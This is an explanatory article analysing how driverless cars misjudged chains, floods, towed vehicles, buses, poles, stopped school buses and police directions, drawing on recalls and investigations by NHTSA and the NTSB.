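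Software can also estimate how the occupied cells are moving by comparing one moment's grid with the next. In Tempe this would have shown a patch about the size of a person and a bicycle moving steadily toward the car's lane, however the classifier labelled it. Uber later decided to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, which relied on the same principle because it let the car measure motion without a settled label.

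Detecting occupied cells doesn't replace classification. A child waiting at the curb and a mailbox both appear as occupied cells, but the child may run into the road. Steam, spray and drifting plastic bags can reflect laser pulses, so a car that brakes for every occupied cell will brake too often. The method also depends on the sensors picking something up and is meant to find solid objects, so it can miss a thin chain or a sheet of water.

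### Chains and gates

Waymo's cars repeatedly hit barriers that any driver would recognise. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes the recall of 1,212 driving systems because cars running older software had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked about seven such collisions, the earliest in December 2022. Waymo then reported nine more. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025) gives the same total of 16, and nobody was injured.

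These collisions were rare relative to the amount of driving. Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week by May 2025, though it provided fewer during most of the period in question. But the barriers are common at the entrances to parking lots, private roads and apartment complexes.

It is not clear that the software failed to recognise these objects. Waymo attributed the collisions to the way its system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection", and it reported nothing in the field for the cause of the defect. Some cars may have missed a chain completely, while others may have detected a gate but misjudged how to respond, perhaps by expecting it to open or treating the road beyond it as available.

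A chain is hard for a lidar to detect because it is thin. The gap between neighboring laser beams grows with distance. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap is about 7 centimeters at 20 meters and 17 centimeters at 50 meters. These figures are illustrative, and Waymo's sensors may have more closely spaced beams. At both distances, a chain two or three centimeters thick can hang between two beams, while the posts at either end show up clearly and look like the sides of an open entrance. An occupancy grid built from those readings would mark the space between the posts as free.

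A driverless car has to recognise a gate and also judge whether it is moving, because a gate is an obstacle when closed but not when open. If the gate is made of wire mesh, much of the car's laser light passes through it and returns from whatever lies behind.

Waymo had identified these barriers as a weakness before NHTSA asked about them. Its engineers were updating the software when the investigation began. The version that became the official remedy was released on November 7, 2024, and reached the whole fleet by December 26. Waymo said this version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but did not give a rate. The last of the 16 collisions happened on December 11, during the rollout, and the company did not specify which version that car was running. The formal recall followed in May 2025, when every car already had the new software.

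Here experience on the road probably did help, even if it only showed Waymo where to look. We don't know how the engineers used that experience. They may have trained the software on more pictures of chains, changed how it combined its sensors, or made the planner more cautious at entrances. The case involves a novel object only if the older software had no adequate category for a chain or a gate, which the public evidence neither confirms nor rules out.

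### The delivery robot

A sidewalk delivery robot sounds like a better example of something new. It is about the size of a small child, moves on wheels, and uses crosswalks like a pedestrian. On December 27, 2024, a Waymo car in West Hollywood collided with one made by Serve Robotics, according to the AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot*.

Waymo evidently described the same collision in a crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025). The car was turning right on a green light just before 7 p.m. The robot was on the crosswalk of the street the car was about to enter, facing a "don't walk" signal. The robot stopped in the leftmost lane. The car began turning into the rightmost lane, the robot set off again, and the front of the car hit it at 4 mph. Both machines were damaged. The car was inside its operational design domain.

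Waymo did not state in this account how the car had classified the robot, or whether it had detected the robot before starting the turn. The sequence would make sense if the car had detected a stationary object in a lane it did not need and predicted that the object would stay there. That would resemble how Uber's software handled unknown objects. A car could easily make the same mistake with a pedestrian who stopped halfway across the road and then moved again.

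A correct label would have prevented the collision only if it had led the software to predict that the robot would move. Software that could recognise delivery robots might still have predicted that one facing a red hand would wait. A car at 4 mph can stop in well under a meter once its brakes are fully on, so detecting that the object had started to move, without identifying it, might have been enough. That depends on how close the car and the robot were when the robot set off, which Waymo did not report.

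More ordinary objects also appear in the crash data. A second *NHTSA SGO crash report* from Platform Aeronaut describes a Waymo car that collided with a plastic crate in Los Angeles, also in December 2024, at a listed speed of 16 mph. Before the Tempe crash, one of Uber's test cars had hit a bent bollard that leaned out of a bicycle lane into the car's path. If recognition failed in these cases, it failed on everyday objects that were in an unusual place or had lost their usual shape.

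### The flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, in San Antonio according to TTNews. Waymo stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 systems. Waymo defined the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow down but not stop when a flooded lane might be too deep to cross. A car that enters such water can lose control.

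The car had detected the water and registered that it might not be able to get through, but it then responded in a way suited to a large puddle. This is the clearest evidence that driverless cars can fail when they meet something strange even if they recognise it.

Looking for occupied space is also of limited use on a flooded road, which is flat and has nothing standing on it. Still water can reflect a laser pulse away from the car, so that little or nothing comes back. The car needs to know how deep the water is, and neither an object category nor an occupancy grid supplies that. A driver would estimate the depth from the curbs, the wheels of other cars or knowledge of the street, and would often be unsure.

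Under that uncertainty the decision depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the water is too deep, *F* the harm from driving into deep water, and *S* the cost of stopping for water that was safe. Ignoring other options, stopping is the better choice when

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *F*)

If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water is above about 2%. An unnecessary stop is worse on a fast road, because traffic behind may run into the stationary car, and this might explain why the defect appeared on such roads. Waymo gave no cause in its filing.

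On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, so that they were less likely to meet a flooded fast road. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change what the cars would decide if they met one. Waymo called this an interim remedy while it developed a final one. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that the final remedy was missing and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

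Cars that stop for water can also block traffic. During a storm in San Francisco on November 18, 2026, water spouted from manholes on Oak Street and flooded two lanes. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) also describes several robotaxis that could not find a way through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

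The car on Oak Street, like the one in San Antonio, had evidently detected that something was wrong. One continued when it should have stopped, and the other stopped where a human driver could probably have found a way past. More recordings of floods could help software estimate the water's depth, but Waymo would still have to decide how much risk justified blocking a road.

For now, Waymo has dealt with the worst weather by suspending service. It did so in the Bay Area on the day of the storm, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). By the evening of November 22, with heavy rain and unusually high tides expected, it had agreed to pause service again in San Francisco before the storm arrived, according to St. Clair's *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (2026). That pause began at 4 a.m. on November 23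 and had no end date, according to Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026).

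## Why do familiar things in unusual arrangements mislead the car?

Familiar things in unusual arrangements mislead a driverless car because its software predicts what will happen next from what is normal for each kind of thing. Towed vehicles nearly always follow in line behind the tow truck, and utility poles nearly always stand beyond the edge of the road. When a towed vehicle or a pole is positioned differently, the car can detect it and still drive into it. Driverless cars hit a pickup truck, a city bus and a wooden pole in this way, which led to three recalls in 2023 and 2024, though nobody was injured.

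### The pickup towed at an angle

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, with its front wheels trailing and turned to one side. The tow truck was driving straight along the center turn lane, which is not meant for through traffic, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and minutes later, on a stretch of road running in another direction, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup in the same way.

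The first car was traveling at 35 mph, according to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-7013* (2024), and the second at 23 mph, according to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-6878* (2023). The pickup was moving in the same direction, which made the impacts gentler. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) reports "low relative speeds" for both collisions but gives no figures. The collisions caused minor damage to bumpers and a sensor, according to The Autopian's *Waymo robotaxis kept running after two cars hit same pickup truck*.

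Waymo placed the error in prediction, so the cars had evidently detected the pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks but does not describe the motion the software expected. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line behind the tow truck, or drive off in the direction it was facing. Either prediction would have overestimated the room the car had in its lane.

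Some geometry explains why a towed vehicle usually straightens out. Suppose that the tow truck drives straight at speed *v*, and that the towed vehicle's wheels roll at a distance *L* behind the hitch without slipping sideways. Let *θ* be the angle between the towed vehicle and the road, and *δ* the angle at which its wheels are turned. Then

d*θ*/d*t* = −(*v* / *L*) × sin(*θ* + *δ*) / cos *δ*

When the wheels point straight ahead, *δ* is zero and the angle shrinks. If *L* is 3.5 meters, a small angle shrinks by almost two-thirds for every 3.5 meters traveled, and the vehicle is nearly in line after 10 or 15 meters. When the wheels are turned, the angle stops changing only once *θ* = −*δ*, with the wheels pointing along the road and the body still at an angle to it. With its wheels turned by 20 degrees, the pickup would stay at 20 degrees to the road indefinitely, with its trailing wheels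 about 1.2 meters off to one side. A forecast that it was about to straighten would remain wrong for as long as the tow truck drove straight.

Waymo listed both collisions as inside its operational design domain. Its remedy was a software update, and it said only that the update addressed the issue.

Software can also mispredict how other towed objects will move. In May 2024, four months after the last car received the update, a social media video showed a Waymo car repeatedly leaving its lane as it followed a towed tree in Phoenix. NHTSA listed the video in *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024). The following month, NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) how the system handled normally stationary objects that are moving, such as those on a trailer. Neither letter gives a cause for the lane departures. But software that correctly predicts the motion of badly towed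 pickups could still predict that a towed tree will stay still.

### The hidden front of the bus

On March 23, 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out from a stop in San Francisco in front of a driverless Cruise car. The bus then stopped, and the car braked too late and hit the back of it at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*.

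The software had detected both sections of the bus and recognised that it could bend. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the system then wrongly determined that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would move with it. The rear section was slowing down directly ahead of the car, but the car reacted to where it expected the front section to go.

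The assumption that the two halves of a bus move together was correct, since the joint bends but barely stretches. When the rear section slows, the front is therefore slowing too. But the software predicted the motion of the visible rear section from a guess about the hidden front. A simpler system that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle might well have braked sooner.

For the error to occur, the car had to see both sections, then the rear section had to block the front one completely, and then the bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds. The forecast only had to be wrong briefly. Assuming the bus had already stopped, a car braking at 5 meters per second squared would need about 2 more meters to lose its last 10 mph. At an approach speed of 20 mph, a car covers that distance in less than a quarter of a second. Cruise did not publish the approach speed, so this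 only gives a sense of scale.

Cruise's cars encountered similar buses every day, and the company reported no other collision of this kind in more than a million driverless miles. But Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on January 12, ten weeks before the crash, so miles driven on earlier versions could not have exposed it.

Cruise fixed the fault with another software release. It said its tests indicated that this specific problem would not recur, but did not explain how it had changed the prediction.

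### The pole in the alley

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car drove down a Phoenix alley on its way to pick up a passenger. Wooden poles lined both sides, level with the road instead of on a curb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles, according to The Robot Report. The car pulled over and hit a pole on the right side at 8 mph, according to Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-7794* (2024).

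Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood inside the boundaries of the road, and the car's map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
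- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo did not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. A car needs such an estimate to avoid braking for every plastic bag. The pole had a score, so the perception system had detected an object there. It is less clear whether the system had identified the object as a pole.

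Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) that the car classified the pole correctly, but that a software setting marked all utility poles as acceptable to hit. He acknowledges that part of this is speculation. The software could also have mistaken this pole for something softer, in which case a better classifier might have prevented the crash.

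Koopman also says that the map contained no error, because the surface of the alley was drivable, and he calls the map change a workaround. Waymo said its map updates ensured that the map met company specifications near poles, which suggests that it had not met them before. Both could be right, because the map may have described the pavement accurately but broken Waymo's own rule. A better damage score would also have protected the car near poles that nobody had mapped properly. Waymo changed both the software and the map.

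The wrong score could go unnoticed because it rarely mattered. On an ordinary street, a curb on the map keeps the car away from the poles behind it, whatever their score. Koopman suspects the car could have driven down the middle of even this alley without trouble. But it pulled over toward the poles at a point where neither the map nor any nearby object kept it clear of them.

Poles in alleys are common, so the arrangement was unusual only for the system, whose design relied on solid, permanent objects being outside the drivable area or having a high damage score. NHTSA added the crash to an existing investigation of Waymo. Several incidents in that investigation involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the agency closed the investigation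 in July 2025, citing the pole recall and the later recall for chains and gates.

### Why correct recognition can lead to a wrong forecast

A driverless car has to rely on what normally happens. At 35 mph it covers about 16 meters every second, and when it follows another vehicle, it is constantly heading for space that the other vehicle still occupies. It has to predict that the space will be empty by the time it arrives, because it could not keep up with traffic if it only drove toward space that was already empty.

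An object's type is an easy and usually accurate way to predict what it will do. Buses in a travel lane tend to keep moving, and towed objects tend to follow the vehicle towing them. The software in Tempe relied on a similar pattern when it expected a bicycle to continue along its lane. Better recognition does not prevent errors when the arrangement is unusual, and can even strengthen the wrong expectation, as it did with the bus.

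A strong expectation need not cause a crash if the software can revise it. Suppose a car detects a towed vehicle at an angle, and the initial odds are 10,000 to 1 that the vehicle will swing back into line. Suppose also that a stuck vehicle is ten times as likely as one that isn't stuck to stay at that angle for another second. If each second counts as separate evidence, the odds are even after four seconds, and after six they are 100 to 1 that the vehicle is stuck.

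This works only if the software can represent a vehicle that stays at an angle. If the designers left that possibility out, or the training examples never contained it, its starting probability is effectively zero and remains so even when multiplied by ten. The pickup stayed at an angle, so the cars may have had time to detect that their forecast was failing. Waymo did not report how long either car had the pickup in view.

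The software gave too little weight to the contrary evidence from the bus, whose rear section was slowing. It had no such evidence about the pole, because the fact that an object is stationary does not show how hard it is. The software therefore needed the right estimate of harm from the start.

### Counting the combinations

There are far more arrangements of things than there are things. Suppose that a city street contains 40 ordinary elements, such as buses, tow trucks, poles, cones and cyclists. The number of different sets of *k* elements that can be chosen from *n* is

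*C*(*n*, *k*) = *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)

Forty elements of a street can form 780 pairs, 9,880 sets of three and 91,390 sets of four. A 41st element adds only one item to the list of things to recognise, but it creates another 9,880 sets of four.

These figures leave out how the things in each set relate to each other. A tow truck and a pickup count as one pair whether the pickup is parked nearby, following in line or sticking out into the next lane. If any two things could relate in just five ways, the 9,880 sets of three would become 1,235,000 arrangements, although many would be physically impossible. No developer could record and label examples of them all.

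Most combinations need no special response. A car passing a mailbox, a parked van and a cyclist can usually treat them as three separate things, even if it has never seen them together. Cruise's daily encounters with articulated buses support this, since its cars must have met the buses in many combinations with other traffic without having the same collision. If only one in a thousand sets of four needed special treatment, about 91 would remain, few enough for engineers to study.

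Software that generalises can also cover many arrangements with one principle. The towing equation above applies to a trailer, a properly towed car and the pickup in Phoenix, with only the lengths and the wheel angle changing. A system that had learned this relation and could estimate the wheel angle from the pickup's motion could predict how a badly towed pickup would move without having seen one before.

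This is a good argument against trying to collect every combination, but it is less reassuring about safety, because nobody knows in advance which combinations need a special response. Cruise's software applied a general principle about jointed vehicles to the bus in front of it, and the way it did so caused the crash. Generalising reduces the number of examples a system needs, but a flawed generalisation affects every situation it covers.

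### The same mistake twice

The second strike on the pickup was more than bad luck. Suppose that a car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mishandling some unfamiliar arrangement. If two cars failed independently, they would both mishandle it once in a million times. But the chance of both failing is

*P*(both fail) = *P*(first fails) × *P*(second fails, given that the first did)

When two cars run the same software and meet the same arrangement, the second can be almost certain to fail if the first does. If each car fails once in 1,000 times, both can then fail together about once in 1,000 times, rather than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent.

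When cars share a flaw, their failures can bunch together even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 100 cars each meet the same arrangement, with a 1% chance of colliding. If they fail independently, there will be about one collision on average, and ten or more would be extraordinarily unlikely. If either all of them have the same flaw or none do, there is a 99% chance of no collisions and a 1% chance of 100.

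In the two Phoenix encounters, the cars were heading in different directions at different speeds, and the second was approaching an intersection. The error occurred both times, which suggests that it did not depend on precise timing. The bus fault did depend on timing, and Cruise knew of only one collision even though it had the same faulty software on 300 systems.

Human drivers differ in attention, caution and experience far more than two copies of a program do. They still share habits, though, and a second person might also have misjudged a pickup towed that way.

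Because both cars encountered the same tow truck, their collisions with the pickup are poor evidence that such towing is common, and they don't contradict Waymo's view that the arrangement was exceptionally rare. The collisions are better evidence that the cars' shared software would fail again in the same arrangement. Testing ten identical cars in one arrangement reveals little more than testing one car ten times, because they all run the same software.

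The companies can also correct a shared error everywhere at once, and Cruise presented this as one of the great benefits of driverless cars over human drivers. In practice the speed varied:

| Recall | Systems | Collisions described | Days from first crash to start of software update | Days until every car had the full remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus | 300 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Towed pickup | 444 | 2 | 9 | 32 |
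| Utility pole | 672 | 1 | 8 | 16 |

Waymo kept its ride service running while it updated the cars after the pickup collisions, so some cars with a known fault may have carried passengers for weeks. The company judged the risk to be low because the arrangement was so rare and the impacts were mild.

In each case, the engineers developed a correction within days of the first crash, working from one or two collisions they could study in detail rather than thousands more examples. Neither company disclosed whether it had retrained a model, rewritten a rule or done both, so it is hard to tell how much any extra training data helped. More driving beforehand might have revealed the faults sooner, perhaps as near misses, but only if the cars had been running the faulty software and somebody had noticed the error.

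A flaw in shared software can affect more cars as a fleet grows. The pickup recall covered 444 Waymo systems, while the company's June 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes covered 3,871, according to NHTSA (2026).

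## What does the car do when traffic rules conflict or a person overrides them?

When two demands on a driverless car conflict, the car follows the one its software ranks higher, and its developers may never have anticipated the conflict. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove past them while the red lights were still flashing, because the software had calculated that the cars were in the way. A car can also fail when a person directs traffic. In November 2026, Waymo announced a recall after a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer.

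### How a feature meant to help buses made cars pass them

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to NHTSA figures cited by CBS News. In the failures behind the school-bus recall, Waymo's cars had stopped or begun to stop, as the law requires. The failures came from features meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features make sense when a car is blocking a city bus that is trying to leave a stop.

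In its recall report, Waymo explains how the two goals came into conflict:

1. The car stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software calculated that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The car moved off to get out of the way.
4. It passed the bus before the lights had gone off or the arm had folded in.

A simple planner could weigh these goals by comparing expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the car is blocking the bus, and *B* the cost of blocking it. Let *q* be the probability that the bus's stop signals are active, and *V* the cost of passing it illegally. The car moves when

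*p* × *B* > *q* × *V*

If the developers set *V* at 100 times *B* and the software estimates that the signals are almost certainly active, the car will never move, because *p* cannot exceed 1. Such a planner would drive past the bus only if its developers had set *V* far too low or left it out of the decision. Waymo did not publish how its planner weighs such goals, so this is only a sketch. But the remedy works like a strict ranking, in that the corrected software no longer puts getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus with active signals.

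The event that brought in federal investigators may have had a different cause. In Atlanta on September 22, 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street toward the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered right to clear the front corner of the bus, crossed in front of it and drove down its whole left side. Students were getting off on the right. The car passed both the stop arm and the crossing control arm, a bar at the front of the bus that makes children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them.

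Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If so, the car may have been beside the bus before it could see the sign, and a better ranking of goals would not have helped. Waymo said the first known event caused by the recalled fault happened on the same day, but it described a car that slowed to 5 mph rather than one that stopped, and it did not name the city.

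### A fault that arrived with an update

Waymo's cars already had the feature for priority vehicles, but they began to misuse it only with the August 2025 release, which changed the prediction software. That release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

A change to the prediction method can make a harmless feature dangerous. Suppose a feature moves the car whenever the software estimates a more than 50% chance that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. If the old method gave 30% for a car waiting near a school bus and the new method gave 60%, cars would start driving past school buses even though nobody had edited the feature. The new method might still be more accurate on average.

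Miles driven before the update could not have exposed the error, as with Cruise's bus fault. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, the month before the update.

Developers guard against such errors with regression tests, running new software through old situations to check whether its behavior has become worse. A stopped school bus seems an obvious situation to include. Waymo did not say whether it had tested for one or how the fault went undetected. The failure may have occurred only in a particular layout that the tests did not contain, such as a car standing where a bus would soon need to go.

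Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing "increased rates" of events in which cars passed buses with the stop arm out. An increase implies that some such events had happened before. NHTSA had a single incident on file when it opened its investigation that month, but it judged that similar incidents had probably happened already, given that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The August release may therefore explain the increase without explaining every case.

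On October 30, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. The company installed it in stages from November 5 to November 17, finishing 56 days after the first known event. Cruise and Waymo had corrected their whole fleets much faster after the collisions with the bus, the towed pickup and the pole.

### Twelve citations and nineteen violations

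Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, dated between September 25 and November 14. The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm, and by November 20 it had documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the school year began. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to the company, put the average at 1.5 a week. In one recording, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

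Waymo's total includes only citations it traced to the priority-vehicle fault, while the district's includes every violation it had on video, whatever the cause. At 1.5 a week, 19 violations represent about 13 weeks, so the district's count began before most of the fleet had the faulty release. Some of those violations may have had another cause, such as a car that failed to detect the signals. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations, according to Claims Journal.

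The district also wrote that five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo assured it, in a letter of November 5, that software updates were in place. That assurance was premature, because Waymo had only just begun installing the correction and did not finish until November 17. The five violations do not prove that the correction failed, since the most recent one known to the district was on November 14, NewsNation reported, and some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software.

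The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, NHTSA's director of defects investigation emailed the company to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times, whether it had a suitable software fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on December 2 to issue a recall.

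Waymo kept its cars on the road during school hours. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company considered its November software update sufficient. After the San Antonio flood in 2026, by contrast, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive before it had a final remedy.

### Violations after the fix

Better evidence that the correction had not worked came on December 1, when the district recorded another Waymo car passing a bus as students were boarding. Every affected car had received the new software two weeks earlier. In a Reuters story copied by the AI Incident Database, the district said the incident "indicates that those programming changes did not resolve the issue".

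*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, puts the district's total at 24 by the middle of January 2026. Education Week (2026) gives 23. The district therefore recorded four or five new violations in about eight weeks, which included school holidays, compared with 1.5 a week in the fall. The correction probably reduced the problem in Austin, but the numbers are small and the reduction could be partly luck.

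The NTSB began its own investigation on January 23. Its preliminary account of one violation, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a failure unlike the one in the recall. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

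While the car waited, three human drivers passed the bus from behind. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver went past in the lane beside the car. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on past the extended stop arms, and the driver behind it followed.

The car acted correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer about whether the bus's signals were active. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software was trying to get out of the bus's way, so Waymo's correction could have worked as intended and still not have prevented this. A rule that ranks staying stopped above everything else protects children only if the car knows that the signals are active, and this car was relying on a person to tell it.

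A car could treat such an answer as evidence instead of as an order. Suppose that before asking, it puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that remote staff answer this kind of question correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the odds become

9 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.18

This gives a probability of about 16% that the signals are active. As with the flooded road, if the wrong move is 50 times as bad as a needless wait, any probability above about 2% justifies waiting. The car could ask a second person or wait for the bus to move. These numbers are invented, and the NTSB has not reported the car's confidence level, what the agent could see or how the software used the agent's answer. The NTSB is still investigating the probable cause, and is also examining an incident two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

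In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its original investigation with the recall query, which reviews whether a recall's fix was adequate. The agency kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a summary of the agency's filing. The query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but the agency had not reached a finding by late November.

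The fix may have reduced the number of incidents per week even though most of them came after it, because the period before it was short. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the eight weeks before November 17 and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the weekly number had fallen from 2.5 to 1. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

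NHTSA's December 2025 request for information also covered more than Waymo's defect. NHTSA asked about any car that passed a bus that was loading or unloading, preparing to, or finishing, which would include the car that received the wrong answer from remote assistance. The query should help here, since NHTSA intends to find out what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy was good enough.

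Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer vacation, and a car can pass a bus without being cited. The first event that Waymo traced to the original fault did not lead to a citation.

### The comparison with human drivers

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, as five did on East Oltorf Street. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. The company said its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, Axios reported. It also said its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

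The pedestrian figure doesn't measure how often the cars break this law. None of the cars in the recalled incidents hit anybody, so a company could have an excellent injury record and still break the law often. Waymo argued in the recall report that its cars' sensors could still detect people while the cars passed the buses. That reduces the danger but cannot remove it, because a car at 20 mph needs almost 6 meters to stop with its brakes fully on, and a child may step out from behind the bus with less room than that.

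A fair comparison would use the number of violations per encounter with a school bus that had its signals on. Waymo's recall report does not give that rate. We can't calculate it from the events of January 12 either, because the NTSB chose them for study after a Waymo car had passed the bus. Nobody has counted the human drivers who stopped at the buses that Waymo's cars passed.

The school district's police raised a different objection. Assistant Chief Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning, and that was concerning to us."

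Part of this difference comes from opportunity, because a ticketed commuter meets only a few stopped buses a year, while a fleet meets them all over the city every school day. In October 2025, Waymo's cars nationwide drove about as far each week as 8,000 people who each drive 13,000 miles a year. If 19 of those people had each passed a stopped bus once, none of them would be a repeat offender.

Pickford's objection still has merit, because a fine works by changing the driver's behavior. A $300 ticket may make one person more careful the next morning, but a ticket for a Waymo car has no effect on the next car until engineers find the error and install new software. Meanwhile, the company has a warning that a human driver would be expected to act on at once. For parents, the rate per encounter is the better measure of danger. But the district was asking whether the company had responded quickly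 enough to known violations, which a low rate doesn't show.

### Was the school-bus rule ambiguous?

People describe three different problems as ambiguous traffic rules:

- **Conflicting rules:** two demands apply and the car cannot meet both, as with the stopped ambulance and the solid line.
- **Transferred authority:** a person with the right to direct traffic replaces the usual rule, as when a police officer holds back cars that have a green light.
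- **No stated answer:** the law does not settle what to do. If four cars reach a four-way stop at the same moment, the usual rule of yielding to the driver on the right gives nobody priority.

The law on school buses fits none of these descriptions. Many states let oncoming traffic pass a stopped school bus if a median divides the road, which could confuse a driver, but East Oltorf Street has no median. Some states also require drivers to yield to a city bus leaving its stop, but a school bus with its red lights flashing is not leaving its stop.

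The conflict existed only in the software, between a clear legal duty and a goal that Waymo had given its cars. The failure still belongs under rule ambiguity, because the car stopped for the bus and then put the goal ahead of the duty. This classification is open to dispute, since the error began earlier, when the software wrongly predicted that the car was blocking somebody. The car would have stayed stopped if the software had gotten either step right.

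The January incident belongs in a different category because the car had to determine whether the signals were active, not which rule to follow. Violations that look identical on a bus camera can therefore have at least two causes, and correcting one leaves the other in place.

Stopped school buses are common, and Waymo's cars had met many of them, but the cars had no ranking of which goal came first. Extra miles on the August release would have produced more violations and so might have exposed the fault sooner, but recordings of people driving past buses would not have supplied that ranking. More data could help with recognition. In December 2025 Waymo collected recordings of the Austin district's buses, including different light patterns and conditions, according to The Texas Tribune and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.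 A few weeks later, the car on East Oltorf Street still needed help with recognition.

Waymo's software has also prioritized badly in other situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed by Waymo, says cars drove into freeway construction zones partly due to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

### When a police officer directs traffic

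Police officers direct traffic at intersections when a signal fails, after a crash or at a large event. Their directions override the lights and signs, so a car that correctly reads a green light may still have to wait.

On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond to officers and other emergency staff who direct traffic by hand at intersections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. The car had been following an officer's directions when the officer was temporarily obstructed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, says the cars could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals and that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently Waymo's whole fleet. Waymo had finished updating the cars on November 6, nearly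 two weeks before it filed.

The car obeyed at first, so it had evidently recognised the officer and interpreted the signal correctly. The most likely explanation is that the software treated the order as lasting only while the car could detect the officer. Once the officer was out of view, perhaps behind a passing truck, the ordinary rules would have applied again. If so, the car had useful information and then lost it, as Uber's car did in Tempe.

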